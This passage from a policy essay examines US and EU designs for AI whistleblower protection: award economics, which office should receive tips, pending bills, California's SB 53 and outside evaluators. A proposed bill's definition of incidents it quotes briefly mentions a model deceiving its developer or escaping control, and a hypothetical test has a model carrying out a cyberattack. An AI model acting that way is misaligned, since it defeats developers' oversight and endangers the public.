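If an AI law did create a violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million, as California's SB 53 does, a whistleblower would get nothing under the SEC's rules, because the sanctions must exceed $1 million. Without that threshold, a 30 percent award would be at most $300,000. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity, so even $300,000, if guaranteed, would have replaced only about 15 percent of it.

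No award is guaranteed. A whistleblower breaks even on average if the amount collected, multiplied by the award percentage and the chance of getting paid, equals the loss. For a $2 million loss, the agency would have to collect the following amounts.

| Chance of an award | If the award is 30 percent | If the award is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $6.7 million | $20 million |
| 50 percent | $13.3 million | $40 million |
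| 10 percent | $67 million | $200 million |
| 1 percent | $667 million | $2 billion |

Someone with internal documents and a good lawyer should have much better odds than the average person who writes to the SEC, so the last row is probably too pessimistic. But even with 10 percent odds, the sanction would have to be $67 million at the highest award rate, about a fifth of all the civil penalties the SEC obtained in fiscal 2026.

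The table assumes that anyone who reports loses their equity. If the chance of losing it were 60 percent, close to the rate of retaliation in Beri and Baker's sample, every figure would fall by 40 percent, and $67 million would become $40 million. But the table also leaves out future salary, the lawyer's share and years of waiting, which would all raise the figures.

Fines that rise with a company's revenue could reach these amounts. One percent of revenue, the maximum fine that Gitau and colleagues want to add to S. 1792, would be $200 million for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. A 30 percent award would then be $60 million, which would justify risking $2 million even with a one-in-thirty chance of receiving it. So an award program could work for AI, but only alongside a law that makes the danger illegal and sets fines far above $1 million.

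### Paying without a sanction

The government could pay a fixed amount that does not depend on a fine, such as $500,000 for a tip that leads a developer to repair a serious flaw or delay a release. Such a payment could cover dangers that break no law and might arrive within months. It would also reward tips that stop a company before it breaks the law, when there would be no sanction from which to pay a percentage award.

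The drawbacks of a fixed payment with no fine are cost and abuse. Congress would have to provide the money or charge developers a fee, since no wrongdoer would be paying. Beri and Baker note that an award should always be smaller than the sanction, because otherwise a whistleblower and a company could stage a violation and split the profit. Without a fine, that safeguard is missing, and an engineer might leave a flaw in place for a friend to report.

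A compensation fund would be harder to exploit. It would replace only what a person lost by reporting, such as forfeited shares, salary and legal fees. If ten people a year each lost $2 million, it would cost $20 million, a third of what the SEC awarded in fiscal 2025. It could pay during a retaliation case and recover the money from the employer if the worker won. It would not attract people hoping to get rich, but for people who already want to report, covering their losses may matter more than offering an award.

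Under either scheme, someone would have to decide whether a reported danger was real, often before it caused any harm and without a court ruling to rely on. No one at the Labor Department or the SEC is responsible for making that decision.

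## Sending tips to an office that understands AI

Someone has to decide whether a reported danger is real, and LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommends that any federal AI whistleblower law create a formal way to report, such as a hotline or a designated office that receives tips, processes them and perhaps replies. The railroad and trucking laws that protect people who report hazards already require an agency to set up something similar. An AI office could also be the partner agency that OSHA lacks in AI cases.

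### Ten days before a release

Suppose the company has not yet fired the researcher from the earlier example. On a Monday she sends the office the results of a test in which the new model planned and carried out a serious cyberattack. The company will release the model in ten days.

The office first has to find out whether the tip is genuine. The whistleblower may not want to give her name, so staff need an encrypted channel that lets them question her without learning who she is. They can ask which version of the model the company tested, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the attack took, and how much a human helped. Her answers could show within a day or two whether she has first-hand knowledge of the test.

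They would also help with the technical question, because "failed a safety test" can mean very different things. A model that does something dangerous once in 200 attempts with its safeguards off is less alarming than one that does it half the time in the version customers will get. Staff can judge some of this from the test records, but to be confident they would need access to the model to rerun the test.

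Asking the company for that access could expose her. If only six people saw the result and the office asked for that test, the company would know that one of them had talked. A careful office would ask for all the model's recent cyber tests, or add hers to a set it runs on every new model. It would also have to protect what she sent, since criminals could use a working attack method and competitors would like to see how the company tests.

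Before the ten days are up, the office has to ask the company to wait, order it to wait, refer the case to an agency that can give that order, or close the file. A later decision might still help if the company runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it, but no one can recall a model once the company has published it for anyone to download.

### Two offices that already exist

LawAI suggested sending tips to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It reasoned that the office receiving tips should have experience with sensitive AI information, and that BIS was already collecting the reports that the Biden administration required from leading developers. The suggestion therefore depended on the Trump administration continuing to require those reports in some form after revoking the order behind them in January 2025.

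BIS's legal power is now a better argument for sending tips there. It can subpoena documents, and export controls can work on a model quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). So BIS might be able to stop the researcher's model before its release. But export law covers foreign access to technology, so it suits a hacking tool much better than a chatbot that harms children in the United States. BIS would also probably need someone else to tell it whether the researcher was right.

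That office would most likely be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. If it already had the researcher's model, it could rerun her test within days without revealing that anyone had complained, which BIS could not do. Otherwise, it would have to ask the company for the model, and the company could refuse. CAISI cannot order a delay either.

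Companies might also share less with CAISI if their own staff could report them to it. That worry seems weaker than it did a year ago, because refusing the government has become riskier. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the administration's current framework for new models "voluntary" in name only. CAISI's capacity may be a harder problem. OpenAI has proposed a federal scheme in which CAISI would assess models, and Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. Handling urgent tips would take time from the same staff.

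CAISI is also not a regulator, so a report to it may not count as a protected disclosure under S. 1792. The researcher could argue that CAISI belongs to a department that does regulate, but she would risk losing her job if that argument failed. If Congress wants tips to go to the government's best testers, it should name CAISI in the bill.

### The regulators in the new bills

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. Its original text would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and, within 180 days, a confidential way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident".

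The researcher's warning would not qualify, because a failed test before release is not an incident. An incident means unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The text has a separate channel for catastrophic risks that have not yet caused harm, but only large developers can use it. The Under Secretary must review what developers send but only "may" review reports from the public.

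She could still write to the Under Secretary informally. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend a model for 45 days after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million a day. But the Under Secretary could not subpoena the company's test results, and the Secretary would not have to act on her letter.

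Her identity would be only partly protected. The July text limits reports to officials who need to see them, but it also lets state attorneys general sign up to receive them, and the reporting section has no specific rule against revealing a source to the company. The bill does not protect her job. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill's sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections in their earlier draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

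That draft came closer to combining an expert office with protection for the people who use it. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes both the whistleblower protections and a CAISI established by statute, with $100 million a year and special powers to hire experts. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it overrides so many state laws.

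By December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger bills had appeared: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats and a Republican. The table uses Hashim and colleagues' comparison for the three bills.

| Office | Power to stop a release | Who would test the model |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Indirect, through export controls | Probably CAISI |
| CAISI today | None | Its own staff, if the company agrees |
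| FRONTIER regulator (revised) | Can block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Independent verification organizations |
| MONITOR regulator | Must approve a model before release | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI regulator | Can block models that look unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Under MONITOR, the researcher's tip would arrive while the company was waiting for permission, so the regulator could withhold approval while it checked. The SAFE AI Act might be even faster, because she could take her results to a government evaluator in the same building who already had access to the model and could rerun the test that afternoon. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to see things its way, or hope for a job there. Most of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to take effect, although the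 Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

It is less clear what these bills would do for the person sending the tip. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) covers incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers but doesn't mention whistleblowers. Neither does Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three bills. Both are summaries, so their silence is weak evidence about the full texts. If the bills do lack whistleblower protections, passing S. 1792 alongside any of them would provide most of what's missing, because S. 1792 protects reports to regulators and the new office would be one.

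### What California and the EU have built

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, protects employees of advanced AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports and sends monthly updates to the person who made the report. The state's Office of Emergency Services separately takes reports of safety incidents from companies and the public.

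The researcher's job is to test models, so SB 53 probably covers her. It would not cover a salesperson who saw the same results, or an outside contractor. LawAI praised an early version of the bill for including contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final law leaves them out. The researcher would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic, which the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* summarizes as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that shut down one hospital might not meet that threshold.

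But SB 53 gives her another option, because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. In Bullock and Arnold's example, the company misdescribes its test results, so she could report a violation of law if the risk was large enough. Bullock and Arnold devised the example before California passed SB 53, which has closed part of the gap it illustrates.

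California can do less about the model itself. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is little to a company with billions in revenue, and SB 53 gives no state office the power to halt a release. There are no official figures yet on how many employees have used the law, but the Attorney General must publish anonymized totals every year from January 2027.

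The European Union has put its AI tip line and technical staff in the same office. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an encrypted whistleblower tool at its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and staff can reply with questions. However, EU whistleblower protection did not cover reports about the AI Act itself until August 2, 2026. Before then, someone who reported a breach of the Act was protected only if the breach also involved another area of law, such as product safety.

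The Commission's power to enforce the rules on these models began the same day. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, ignoring a dangerous test result may break the law. If an American statute imposed the same duty, the distinction between reporting a danger and reporting a violation would matter much less.

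The tool may be of limited use to a researcher in San Francisco. She can send a report, but EU countries apply the protection through their own employment laws, which probably would not stop an American company from firing her in California. No public figures seem to exist on how many people have used the tool.

### One protected recipient or several

Designating an office to receive reports might make companies less worried about their trade secrets. LawAI worries that a law protecting every disclosure could expose secrets to competitors and spread instructions for misusing a model. It suggests that if developers are worried about leaks, lawmakers could protect only reports to a designated office that handles them securely.

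The researcher may also face a trade-secret lawsuit. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If she reports a danger that breaks no law, S. 1792 might stop the company from firing her but not from suing her over the test results. She could argue that the lawsuit was itself retaliation, but it would be safer for Congress to extend the immunity to any confidential report that the bill protects.

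But making one office the only protected recipient seems a bad trade. Every federal candidate in the table is in the Commerce Department, which already influences which models reach the public. An employee who thought the department had cleared a model too hastily would have no other protected place to report it. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary would choose the official in charge, who would not need Senate confirmation or have a fixed term, and the bill would provide no funding for the office.

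*Congress moves at tech pace* cites the Cyber Safety Review Board as a warning. The government set up the board in 2022 to investigate major hacks, but without a statute behind it. In January 2025 a departmental memo dissolved the board while it was investigating a breach of US telephone networks. CAISI could be dissolved in a similar way, because a Commerce Secretary created it and Congress has not written it into law. It makes sense to send tips to an expert office by default and keep the Attorney General and Congress as alternatives, both of which S. 1792 already includes.

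The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could be another. A bill introduced in October, the FTC Whistleblower Act of 2026, would protect current and former employees who report violations of consumer protection or antitrust law to the agency. It would apparently offer money as well. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026) mentions "incentives" to come forward but gives no amounts, and *FTC Whistleblower Award Program Bill Introduced With Plans for Reintroduction Next Session* (Nguyen, 2024) describes the bill's predecessor as an award program. If the researcher's company misled customers about its safety tests, the FTC could pursue the company without having to show that it deceived investors. Like the SEC, though, the FTC could do little about a danger that the company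 had described honestly.

### Talking to an outside evaluator

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports Korbak's account that the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Korbak says talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

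Whichever account is right, S. 1792 would probably not have protected a conversation with METR, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. A lawyer could argue that an evaluator working with the company counts as a colleague with authority to investigate, but that argument is hard to reconcile with the evaluator's independence. SB 53's list of recipients does not include outside evaluators either.

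The researchers would be in a stronger position if they had raised the same concerns with a manager or a public official. If they could show that those reports contributed to the firings, both S. 1792's Labor Department procedure and SB 53 would require OpenAI to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information.

One reason to leave evaluators off the list is that companies give them access voluntarily, under confidentiality agreements, and might stop if any employee could share anything with them. But an evaluator who hears only what management approves may miss the most important problem. Congress could protect employees who give an evaluator information about the subject of its evaluation, provided the evaluator has agreed to keep it confidential. Gitau and colleagues want a different protection, for evaluators who report a danger.

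The question will matter more if Congress makes outside evaluation compulsory. The July FRONTIER text requires the largest developers to give their verification organizations access to personnel as well as records. An employee whom the company had to make available could therefore answer an evaluator's questions, be fired for what she said, and have no protection under that bill. Under the SAFE AI Act the evaluator would be a government official, so S. 1792 would probably protect her for giving the same answers.
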